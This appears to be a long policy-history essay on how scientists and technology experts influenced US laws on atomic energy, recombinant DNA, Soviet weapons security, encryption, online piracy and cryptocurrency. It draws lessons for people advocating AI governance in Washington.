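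## How scientists shaped policy on nuclear weapons and genetic engineering

Historians can study effects that take too long to appear in short field experiments, such as those of ten years of contact between a scientist and a senator. They can follow a proposal from its first draft to the final vote, and can often show how an expert's idea got into a law.

These cases cannot show how often the same approach works, because historians write about scientists who changed a law and seldom about equally well-prepared groups that nobody in Congress ever called. Participants can also misremember. Two of the scholars behind the 1991 program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons wrote in a memoir that the Senate passed it on November 28, as part of the annual defense bill. Senate records show that the Senate voted on November 25, on an amendment to a different bill. That error is harmless, but much of the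 evidence about who persuaded whom also depends on participants' memories, and there is no official record to check them against.

The four cases below include defeats, but because all four are famous, they are almost useless for estimating a new group's chances. They can still help readers understand how experts gain influence.

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb, tried to change how the government would use the bomb. A committee led by the physicist James Franck argued that dropping it on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited area would start an arms race, which only international control could stop. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, the government's advisory group on the bomb, the Interim Committee, sided with its own panel of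 four eminent scientists, who disagreed with Franck. Arthur Compton, the Chicago laboratory's director, sat on that panel and was the Chicago scientists' main link to the Interim Committee.

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made atomic energy a public issue, and the Interim Committee already had draft legislation. The May-Johnson bill would have created a powerful part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and imposed prison terms on people who broke its secrecy rules. President Truman called for quick passage on October 3. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's leading science administrators. Three of the four scientists on the committee's scientific panel found it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. One of them, Robert Oppenheimer, supported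 it "halfheartedly", according to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*.

Many less prominent scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, hated the bill. They had put up with military secrecy during the war and wanted to talk freely about physics again. They sent so many protests that the House Military Affairs Committee began rewriting the bill, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. In November they formed a federation. *Atomic Power*, a newspaper report from that month, said more than 90% of 1,300 scientific workers on the bomb had joined. The group soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which now campaigns to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

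The federation's Washington headquarters was a small office with one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. But it had large allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a major group of labor unions.

The scientists also had time to organize, because senators were arguing over which committee should handle the bill. The Senate settled this by creating a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, who introduced a rival bill on December 20. His bill put atomic energy, including weapons, under full-time civilian commissioners. Truman dropped his support for May-Johnson, though the scientists were not the only reason. His budget staff had warned him that May-Johnson would give him too little control over the commission.

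Groves fought the new bill, and may have leaked a story to a columnist about Russians seeking atomic secrets, according to the Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*. Willie Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, met FBI agents in a coffee shop every week, partly to head off suspicion. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on June 1, 1946, and the House passed its version on July 20. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed most of the substantive amendments, according to the Atomic Archive history, and Truman signed the McMahon Act on August 1.

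FAS's *Our History* calls the federation "instrumental" in passing the act, which seems fair, although the federation may be biased about its own influence. The scientists got civilian control but much less openness than they wanted. The act kept strict secrecy rules, with a maximum penalty of death for revealing atomic secrets in order to harm the United States. The scientists also failed to get international control, which many of them cared about most. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

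This case counts against a simple version of the trust claim. The scientists whom officials knew best mostly accepted May-Johnson, while scientists they knew less well helped defeat it by finding a senator who needed expert allies and putting public pressure on everyone else. The case also complicates the timing claim, because the side with a bill ready lost. The federation's Washington office evidently helped it work with McMahon's committee, but much of the early pressure came from laboratories hundreds of miles away.

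### The president's own scientists

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower brought outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Scientists have seldom had better access to a president. PSAC's members had other jobs, mostly at universities and companies, and came to Washington for regular meetings. Several hundred more scientists served on its panels, and a dozen or so worked full-time for the president's science adviser, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. The scientists were there partly as a check on federal agencies, which tended to recommend what served their own interests.

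PSAC's 1963 report on pesticides was one of its successes. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alarmed the public the year before, and the chemical industry was attacking her. PSAC supported many of her concerns and recommended that the government work toward ending the use of long-lasting poisons such as DDT. Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* describes the report as an example of the advisory system at its best. But the government did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972.

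The same chapter describes a weakness of part-time panels. Advisers gave a useful warning about the supersonic transport (SST), a planned passenger jet, but officials had forgotten it by the time they chose the engines. As Primack and von Hippel explained, "committees come and go, the problems remain". Permanent staff can remind officials of old advice, which is an argument for having at least some experts in Washington full-time.

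PSAC's members also had to decide what to do when a president ignored them. In March 1968, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had served on its panels, published an article in *Scientific American* explaining why missile defenses would be easy to defeat. Garwin later described the article in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* as a public summary of the panels' work. In 1969, President Nixon asked Congress to fund a missile defense system called Safeguard, and scientists testified against it. The Senate came within one vote of blocking the system that August.

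Officials who wanted Safeguard cited experts too. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said an outside panel had found the equipment suitable for the job. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, objected that it had never made the recommendations Foster attributed to it, as Primack and von Hippel recount in *Invoking the Experts*. The episode fits Haas's warning that officials may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made.

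Garwin also led a review of the SST for Nixon in 1969. It recommended that the government stop paying for the plane, but the White House kept the report secret until opponents sued. Meanwhile, Garwin testified against the project to Congress, which ended its funding in March 1971.

Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973 and gave some of the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation. The usual explanation is that members and former members had publicly opposed Nixon's programs, and Stever (2002) accepted this as an immediate reason in *In War and Peace*. Nixon also wanted a smaller White House staff. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, but presidents did not have a council comparable to PSAC again until 1990.

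PSAC supports the claim about trust, since its advice mattered most to presidents who respected its members. It also shows how fragile such an arrangement can be, because a president could end it alone, and one did when advisers used in public what they had learned in private. AI specialists who advise a president may face the same choice between staying quiet, which lets officials ignore them or misuse their names, and speaking out, which may keep the next group from being invited in. Later scientists lost a good deal of access because PSAC's advisers spoke out, yet Garwin's testimony may have done more to stop the SST than another confidential memo would have.

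The committee is also evidence against a strict version of the presence claim. Bethe taught at Cornell and Garwin worked for IBM in New York, but regular visits were enough because the president had already included them in policy discussions.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to put off the riskiest experiments, and scientists around the world did so. In February 1975, at a meeting at Asilomar in California, researchers agreed to keep avoiding the most worrying experiments. For others, they proposed safety levels based on the risk and using bacteria that had been disabled so they could not survive outside the laboratory.

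Most of the scientists depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for money, so they knew the officials who would have to turn their rules into policy. NIH issued detailed guidelines for genetic engineering research in June 1976, 16 months after the scientists' conference, and researchers who wanted its grants had to follow them. The scientists had persuaded the federal government to adopt their own rules without needing a vote in Congress.

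But the Asilomar meeting also frightened the public. Newspapers that had ignored the subject ran scare stories, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of Harvard's laboratories. Harvard and MIT suspended some of the work while a board of eight citizens studied it. In February 1977 the city council let the research resume under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

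By then most people involved expected a federal law. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and scientists feared that every city would write different rules. Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill in April 1977 and then strengthened it. His version would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

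Universities did not oppose every bill at first. Harvard lobbied for one by Representative Paul Rogers that would have overridden local rules, but stopped supporting it when an amendment weakened that provision. Harley Staggers, who chaired the House committee with jurisdiction, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft another bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that congressional staffers said Harvard's draft contained procedural errors, and that Rogers wrote an alternative. Staggers's request gave Harvard about as much access as an outsider could want, but Harvard still did not get its law, though a draft without errors might have had a better chance.

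During 1977 scientists gave Congress new evidence that genetic engineering experiments were safer than they had feared. Some of it suggested that bacteria could exchange genes with other species in nature. By early October Kennedy had withdrawn support from his own bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributed this to the scientists' campaign, but also reported that junior faculty who objected to senior colleagues' research risked their careers. The biologist Ursula Goodenough said she had dropped out of the debate because she and others felt "very pressured". Scientists may therefore have seemed more united to Congress than they were.

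In December, congressional staff and administration officials, including NIH director Donald Fredrickson, discussed a compromise that would have applied NIH's safety rules to everyone for two years. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman blamed the earlier deadlock partly on scientists who thought any federal role would mean repression. The compromise failed too. Members introduced 16 bills on the subject within a few years, but Congress passed none. NIH relaxed its guidelines as experience accumulated, and companies followed them voluntarily.

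The scientists had good reasons to change their minds, and the epidemics that some people feared from the research have not happened. But the scientists also had an interest in the result. General Electric already held three patents in the field, and Stanford and the University of California had applied for others, according to Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*. Most researchers just wanted to get on with their experiments. In March 1977, according to Distillations magazine, Berg told an interviewer that raising the alarm had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

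Recombinant DNA is a difficult case for the timing claim, because it had public attention, a powerful senator and several finished bills, and Congress still passed nothing. In Kingdon's terms, the "problem" faded before the politics were settled. Once the scientists turned against legislation, they also had the advantage of defending the status quo. The case supports the small-numbers claim better, since 11 people started a worldwide pause and a handful of committee leaders decided what happened to the bills. It gives little support to the presence claim, because the scientists made their most influential decisions in California, though universities later needed lobbyists in Washington.

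### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

In August 1991 hard-liners briefly overthrew the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest with Soviet experts he already knew. He went on to Moscow, met Gorbachev after the coup collapsed, and came home worried about who would control the country's roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons if it broke up.

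Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed letting the Pentagon spend money on securing the weapons, along with food aid, housing for Soviet officers and other help. The American economy was struggling, and many members of Congress did not want to vote for foreign aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on November 13.

Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, had just finished a study of the same problem with several colleagues. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, had paid for it. On November 19 Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two other scholars to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Carter stayed behind to draft a new bill with three of the senators' aides. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast. Nunn and Lugar dropped most of the other aid and presented the bill as a matter of national security.

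The Senate approved the amendment by 86 votes to 8 on November 25, only 12 days after Nunn and Aspin had given up. It allowed the president to use up to $500 million of Pentagon money. Congress settled on $400 million, according to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, which criticizes the program. President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12, and the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks later.

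Nunn later told a White House forum that Carter's report had "an astounding effect". But in those 12 days Lugar also joined, the proposal became narrower, and Soviet officials asked for help in person. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican, said a visiting group of Soviet scientists had made a "very, very compelling case". Another senator mentioned warnings from American intelligence. The administration had not taken a position, so Congress made this large change without a push from the president, which is rare.

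Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, reviewed the evidence for what the foundations had achieved and concluded that Nunn might have passed something similar without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. That is a plausible estimate of Carter's influence. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that he had been interested in the problem since arms talks in Geneva in 1986. Both sponsors therefore already wanted to act, and the study gave them the details and arguments they needed, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict. The study may also have persuaded some of the senators at breakfast, which their theory explains less well.

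The scholars had spent years developing research and contacts in Congress before they knew how they would use them. Carnegie started a program on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million for security research. The foundations also paid for dinners and week-long seminars where scholars met members of Congress. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* reports that both senators already belonged to a Carnegie group on the spread of nuclear weapons. A former member of Carter's Harvard center said that without those earlier relationships, the research might never have reached the senators.

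The program helped remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. By December 2009 it had eliminated or deactivated more than 7,500 warheads, by Lugar's count. It did not at first include the broader aid that Nunn and Aspin had wanted, but Congress allowed some of that aid the next year, after Carnegie paid for the senators and scholars to visit Russia and Ukraine. Carter and William Perry, one of the scholars at the November 19 meeting, then joined the Clinton administration, as NTI (2012) notes, and helped run the program from the Pentagon. Haas thought an epistemic community's influence would last if its experts took government jobs after a crisis, as Carter and Perry did.

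Of the four cases, this one fits Klein's argument best. The analysis was ready, the senators knew the people who brought it, and four people wrote the first draft. It is weaker evidence that experts should move to Washington, because Carter lived in Massachusetts, Perry lived in California, and Hamburg worked in New York. They met the senators often enough to earn their trust, and foundations paid for much of the travel and organization. But they met the senators in person that day, and a mailed report would probably not have led to a drafting session the same afternoon.

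### Who built the technology, and who profited

The histories are least helpful on how experts can win rules that a rich industry opposes, a question that matters a great deal for AI.

| Technology | Who built it | Who stood to profit | What the government controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1945 | The Army, with universities and contractors such as DuPont | Contractors, and perhaps power companies later | The plants, the material and the secrets |
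| Missile defense and the SST | Companies, mostly with federal money | The same companies | Whether the projects continued |
| Recombinant DNA, 1977 | University scientists, mostly with federal grants | Universities and a few companies | Grants, but not private laboratories |
| Soviet nuclear weapons, 1991 | The Soviet state | American contractors, if the program passed | The money for securing them |
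| Advanced AI | Private companies, mostly with investors' money | The companies, their investors and chipmakers | Its own purchases, chip exports and any rules it writes |

In the first four rows, the government owned the technology or paid for most of the work, so officials could often change it by changing the terms of the funding. Congress stopped the SST by refusing to pay for it, and NIH regulated biologists by attaching conditions to grants. Most AI companies would carry on without federal money, so stopping or slowing them requires new rules, which are much harder to pass than a spending cut.

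In 1945 Congress was also nearly certain to pass some law on atomic energy, because the Army could not run the whole field indefinitely under wartime powers. The scientists needed to influence which bill passed more than they needed to persuade Congress to pass one. Congress has no similar need to pass a law on AI.

Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI. Researchers in a young field warned about their own work, local governments acted before Congress, and some of the same institutions then lobbied for a federal law to override local rules. But new evidence about recombinant DNA mostly reassured people, and the companies were tiny. An AI specialist might reasonably copy the Asilomar scientists' practical safety levels. The scientists' success with voluntary rules is a much less reliable guide, because most of them needed NIH's money and nobody had yet invested billions of dollars in going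 faster.

Manhattan Project scientists and members of the President's Science Advisory Committee knew secrets that ordinary members of Congress did not, which made their advice hard to replace. Today, the people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that built it. An independent specialist in Washington may have the trust of a committee's staff but still lack the most important facts.

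## Experts in the fights over encryption, the internet and cryptocurrency

Since the early 1990s Congress has often tried to regulate phone networks, websites and cryptocurrency exchanges owned by private companies. Experts who wanted a say in those laws had to deal with the companies as well as officials, as AI governance specialists do now. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) moved its whole operation to Washington in 1993 to influence policy, which is almost exactly what Ezra Klein recommends, but it left two years later.

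### EFF goes to Washington

Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, started the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in 1990 with John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, and the programmer John Gilmore. Police and Secret Service agents had been seizing the computers of suspected hackers, and the founders wanted to defend the owners' rights. EFF was based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in January 1992 it opened a second office in Washington under Jerry Berman. Berman had been the chief legislative counsel of the American Civil Liberties Union and, according to EFF (1992), had played a major part in three federal privacy laws.

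The new office soon had a success against the FBI, which wanted a law requiring companies to build networks that police could easily tap. Berman organized phone and computer companies against the proposal, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. Ratcliffe, Smith and Berman (1993), in *EFFector*, described a meeting at which Berman explained this strategy to local activists. Smith, one of the activists, suspected that the companies cared more about costs than about civil liberties, but EFF did not mind as long as they helped.

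In January 1993 EFF's board closed the Cambridge office. Running two offices had been expensive, and their staffs had grown apart. The board also argued, as Klein might have, that EFF should be in Washington because "our policy work can only be done effectively there." But in the same announcement, *Major Changes at the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (1993), the board said it had fired good friends and worried that EFF was "in peril for its soul".

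### The wiretapping law

The FBI tried again in 1994. This time its director, Louis Freeh, spent much of his own time lobbying, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Telephony Act (CALEA)* (2005). In March EFF's coalition of companies and privacy groups wrote to the White House to object. But EFF's staff came to believe Congress would pass some version of the bill, so they helped rewrite it. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, two Democrats, introduced a narrower version on August 9. Edwards's bill, *H.R. 4922* (1994), also had a Republican sponsor, Henry Hyde.

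The new bill still required phone companies to make their networks easy to tap, and offered them $500 million for the work. But EFF got the internet and other online services excluded. EFF also got rid of language that would have required companies to let police start taps remotely without the companies' knowledge. Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote in early October, and President Clinton signed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA, on October 25. eWeek's *Bridge to the Hill* (2001) gives the vote as 534 to 1, but voice votes aren't counted.

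Many EFF members felt betrayed. The ACLU and Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another Washington group, had opposed the bill. Rotenberg said that EFF had stopped objecting once the government agreed to pay the phone companies. *Cyberspace confrontation* (Garfinkel, 1994) found that phone companies had given EFF $155,000 of the roughly $1.05 million it raised in 1993. Kapor had given about twice as much as the phone companies.

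EFF's director, Andrew Taubman, told Garfinkel that nobody on the staff had wanted to support a wiretap bill, but that being effective "means being adults". He also said that waiting would have meant a worse deal, because many of EFF's friends in Congress were retiring or losing their seats. Michael Riddle, an EFF member, doubted that the bill had been certain to pass and thought a strong campaign might at least have embarrassed the FBI.

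EFF was probably right that the bill would pass. It had won in 1992 with the phone companies on its side, and by October 1994 it would have had to fight the FBI mostly without them. Republicans won both chambers in November, and Edwards retired. But the biggest concession lasted only until 2005, when the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and many internet phone services. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year. In 2024 Chinese government hackers broke into American phone companies and copied some of the information police had requested under court orders. Security experts had long warned that systems built for police access would attract spies.

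### The split

In October 1994 EFF's board decided to stop playing Washington politics, and Berman left by the end of the year. *Changes in the Wind At EFF* (Meeks, 1994) reported that the board had fired him for mismanaging the organization and its money, and that it also thought policy work had taken over. Berman called the claim that he was fired "baloney". Meeks also reported that board members generally thought Berman had done an excellent job on the wiretap bill, so the compromise itself may not have been why he left.

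EFF's policy staff and several of its corporate donors followed Berman to a new group, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Apple and Microsoft, which had given EFF a combined $235,000 in 1993, helped pay to start CDT.

EFF moved to San Francisco in 1995, at first into Gilmore's basement. Five years later it had five employees and its eighth executive director (EFF 2015). Kapor told The Phoenix that EFF had been "idealistic and naive" about Washington and was not organized well enough for the challenge.

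The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) did much better in Washington. It testified before Congress 12 times in 2000, and Peter Swire, who had been President Clinton's privacy adviser, praised it for being in the room when officials made deals. According to its *Annual Report 2019* (2020), CDT helped draft the bill that became Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If so, the group had a big effect on the internet within two years of opening. But this is its own account, and the House adopted the proposal by 420 votes to 4, so many others wanted it too.

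Other privacy groups distrusted CDT, which got about a fifth of its budget in 2000 from Microsoft and America Online. Several of them formed a coalition in 2001 and left CDT out. Evan Hendricks, one of the organizers, told eWeek that CDT went easy on companies. Berman answered that his donors were often fighting one another, and that groups that stay out of negotiations also "have to take responsibility for what the arena produces."

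EFF recovered by going to court. It had 63 employees by 2015 and still has its headquarters in San Francisco. When it reopened a Washington office in 2006, it sent two lawyers to work on public records cases and told them not to lobby. Barlow told Fox News, in *Electronic Frontier Foundation Would Rather Sue Than Lobby*, that Washington groups compromise too easily because they expect to need the same officials again. EFF's membership had also become an asset, one that Washington policy groups seldom have. After Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance in 2013, EFF raised ten times its usual donations in one week, according to The Verge's *Snowden’s embrace puts EFF back in the spotlight* (2013).

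Berman's career is more informative than EFF's location for someone deciding whether to move to Washington. He had worked there on surveillance law since 1975, long before EFF hired him, and most of EFF's influence in Congress left with him. That fits the finding that lobbyists lose revenue when the senator they know retires, since both kinds of influence depended on personal relationships. EFF's members expected it to refuse deals, but its founders had moved it into work that consisted largely of making them. An AI group could avoid some of that conflict by agreeing in advance on which compromises it would accept, or by leaving the negotiating to a separate group, as EFF and CDT ended up doing by accident.

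### The Clipper chip

Declassified documents show that since 1991 some officials had planned to use the wiretap law as a "beachhead" for limits on encryption, according to MIT's *The Digital Telephony Act (CALEA)*. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it. Police with legal authority could get both halves and decode the calls.

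For this to work, the chip had to send extra data with each call, including its identity and a scrambled copy of the key for that conversation. It also sent a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to check that the data were genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, realized that because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, a user could keep trying random data until the other chip accepted some by chance. This took about 40 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment. The two users could then talk securely, and the police could not recover the key from the random data.

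Blaze's discovery made the front page of the *New York Times* in June. Seven weeks later Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would look for alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. Cantwell came from the Seattle area, where Microsoft is based, and had proposed an amendment to loosen the limits on exporting encryption. She agreed not to press it in return for the letter. The software industry therefore had at least as much to do with the letter's timing as Blaze did. Also, few customers had wanted to buy a phone that the government could tap.

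CDT credits itself with defeating Clipper in 1996. But Gore sent his letter months before CDT existed, so the group can at most have helped stop the proposals that followed.

### Encryption exports

The export rules mattered more to companies. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so for much of the 1990s American companies could freely export only products with weak keys, usually of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Companies complained that foreign customers would buy stronger products from someone else, and many sold weaker versions abroad.

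Cryptographers showed how weak these keys were. In 1998 EFF, by then in San Francisco, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have broken a 40-bit key in about three seconds. Government officials had argued that breaking 56-bit keys took far more money and time. A year earlier, 11 prominent cryptographers and security researchers had published a report explaining that any system for storing spare keys for the police would be expensive, complicated and an obvious target for thieves.

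This advice was some of the best Congress has ever had on a disputed technical question, but it did not settle anything on its own. In 1997 several House committees considered a bill to free encryption exports. The Intelligence Committee worked with the agencies that wanted to keep the limits and had the closest ties to their experts. It rewrote the bill to require a way for police to read encrypted messages, which was the opposite of what the sponsors wanted.

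The software industry kept pushing, and companies formed a well-funded coalition in 1998. By the next year, more than half of the House had cosponsored a new bill. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop most of the limits, perhaps also because it worried about losing Silicon Valley's support before the 2000 election. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and Congress never had to pass the bill.

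A lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also helped. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the rules violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never did. CircleID's *Digital Rights Defender Steps Aside* credits the case with helping to lift the restrictions, which seems reasonable, since the administration knew it might lose. Cindy Cohn, Bernstein's lead lawyer, worked on it from California. EFF therefore didn't need a Washington office to build its machine or make its best legal argument, though the companies did need one to lobby.

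### SOPA and PIPA

Movie studios and record companies wanted Congress to do more about foreign websites that distributed pirated copies of their work. Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House that October. Both bills would have let the government get court orders requiring American internet providers to block access to such sites.

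The blocking would have used the domain name system, which looks up a site's numerical address when someone types in its name. Under the bills, the internet provider's server would have had to withhold the address or send the user somewhere else. Five internet engineers explained in May 2011 that this would interfere with a new security system designed to detect such false answers. Users could also easily switch to foreign servers, some of which criminals might run.

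The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA unanimously that same month. Senator Ron Wyden then blocked it from reaching the floor quickly, as he had with an earlier version. The House Judiciary Committee held one hearing on SOPA. Only one of the six witnesses, a Google lawyer, firmly opposed the bill, and none testified as an independent network engineer. When the committee met to amend the bill in December, several members joked that they weren't nerds, and the majority voted down most of the opponents' amendments.

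The engineers eventually won their main point. In mid-January 2012 both sponsors agreed to set aside the blocking provisions, and the White House said it would not support a bill that tampered with the domain name system. But the public was already protesting by then, and nobody can tell how much the technical arguments would have achieved without that pressure.

On January 18 the English Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, and Google covered its logo and collected more than seven million signatures. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization that was tracking the positions of members of Congress, found that supporters fell from 80 to 65 and opponents rose from 31 to 101 in about a day. Two days after the protest, leaders in both chambers postponed the bills and never brought them back.

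The bills' supporters had friends in Congress. The movie industry's trade group had hired Chris Dodd, a senator for 30 years, to run it, but his connections did little to help against so many angry voters. The protesters, however, only had to keep Congress from acting, and some of the most popular websites in the world helped them. A one-day protest would be much less useful to a group that wanted members to agree on the text of a new AI law, and AI companies control many of the places where the group would try to organize one.

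### Coin Center and the infrastructure bill

In 2014, Jerry Brito helped found Coin Center, the small nonprofit that Klein praised, to argue for laws friendly to cryptocurrency. Klein was almost certainly referring to the August 2021 fight in Congress over the infrastructure bill, though he did not name it.

To help pay for roads and bridges, senators wanted cryptocurrency "brokers" to report their customers' trades to the tax authorities. Congress's tax experts estimated that the provision would raise $28 billion over ten years. But it defined "broker" so broadly that it might have covered people who write software or run the computers that process transactions, and who have no way of knowing who their users are. Wyden and two Republicans, Cynthia Lummis and Pat Toomey, proposed to exempt them. Coin Center supported the amendment, as did larger trade groups and companies such as the exchange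 Coinbase.

The White House preferred a narrower exemption, and the two sides agreed on a compromise within days. By then it was so late that any one senator could block the change. Richard Shelby of Alabama wanted a vote on $50 billion in military spending first. Bernie Sanders objected to that, so Shelby objected to the compromise. The Senate passed the bill with the original definition on August 10, 69 to 30. The House accepted it in November, and President Biden signed it.

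That episode supports part of Klein's argument. The industry was young and unpopular with many Democrats, yet senators from both parties took its experts' objections seriously enough to negotiate a fix in little more than a week. But Coin Center still lost because of a dispute over military spending, even though it was there, had a good argument and knew the right people.

The cryptocurrency industry later got most of what it wanted. In 2022 the Treasury told senators that it did not plan to treat people who merely process transactions as brokers. In December 2024 it issued a rule that covered some services for trading without a middleman, but Congress voted to repeal it, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025.

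### Fairshake

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, visited Washington regularly and gave about $40 million to political campaigns. He supported a bill to regulate cryptocurrency, but it failed after FTX collapsed that November and prosecutors charged him with fraud. The scandal gave the members of Congress he had befriended a reason to avoid the subject.

Other companies then spent far more. Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main donors to the super PAC Fairshake. It and its affiliates spent more than $130 million in the 2024 campaign, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. They spent about $10 million to defeat Katie Porter, a critic of big companies, in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which had jurisdiction over much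 of what the industry wanted, and he had been slow to act on it.

Brown lost by less than four points, but Trump won Ohio by 11, so Brown might have lost anyway. Fairshake may have had more effect on the members of Congress who were watching. In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill that the crypto industry wanted.

In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that companies promise to redeem for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. The bill first fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, when Democrats who had supported it asked for changes. The Senate passed it in June by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and Trump signed it on July 18. Fairshake cannot take all the credit, because Trump wanted the law and his party controlled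 Congress. But the Republicans could not have passed it without Democratic votes.

Fairshake is the best reason to doubt that money still matters as little as Baumgartner and colleagues found before super PACs existed. It could help replace a committee chair instead of having to persuade one, and AI investors have since copied the method.

Coin Center wanted something slightly different from what the companies paid for. One of its main aims was a law saying that programmers who never hold other people's money don't need a license to transmit it, but the stablecoin law did not include that. Three weeks after Trump signed the stablecoin law, a jury convicted Roman Storm, who had helped create a tool for making transactions private, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The House had put the protection Coin Center wanted into a broader bill on cryptocurrency markets,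 which it passed in July 2025.

That bill then met a richer opponent, the banks, which did not want exchanges to pay customers rewards for holding stablecoins because people might move their savings. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for the Senate's version, partly over limits on those rewards, and the Banking Committee postponed its vote. Fairshake had more than $190 million ready for that year's elections, which got senators' attention but could not settle the dispute between the companies and the banks.

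### When the companies change sides

In 2018 Congress weakened Section 230 for the first time by passing FOSTA, which made websites liable for knowingly helping to advertise prostitution. EFF and CDT opposed the bill. They had the same experts and much the same contacts as before, but the big internet companies' trade group had decided to support a revised version of the Senate's bill. FOSTA passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2.

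| Fight | What most of the experts wanted | Where the companies stood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI proposal, 1992 | No law | Phone and computer companies opposed it | No sponsor |
| CALEA, 1994 | No law, or a narrow one | Phone companies went along once the government offered to pay | A narrower law |
| Encryption exports, 1993–2000 | Looser rules | Software companies agreed with the experts | Looser rules |
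| SOPA and PIPA, 2011–12 | No law | Internet companies opposed them, studios supported them | No law |
| Cryptocurrency tax reporting, 2021 | A narrower law | Cryptocurrency companies agreed with the experts | The broad law, which officials later narrowed |
| FOSTA, 2018 | No law | Internet companies switched to supporting it | Law passed easily |

In these six famous fights, experts seldom got all they wanted without a large industry on their side, though six cases are too few to prove a rule. The experts usually contributed by finding the flaw in a proposal or writing the exemption. That could matter a great deal, as it did for the internet services that were exempt from CALEA for 11 years.

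Most of these experts were also trying to stop or narrow something. An AI governance specialist who wants Congress to require safety tests is in a position closer to the FBI's in 1992, when it had a detailed proposal but could not find one member of Congress to introduce it. The FBI got its law two years later by paying the companies' costs, letting critics narrow the bill, and repeatedly sending its director to Capitol Hill. A small nonprofit could let critics narrow its bill, but few have the budget and standing in Washington that the other two tactics require.

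## First-hand accounts of briefing and lobbying lawmakers about AI

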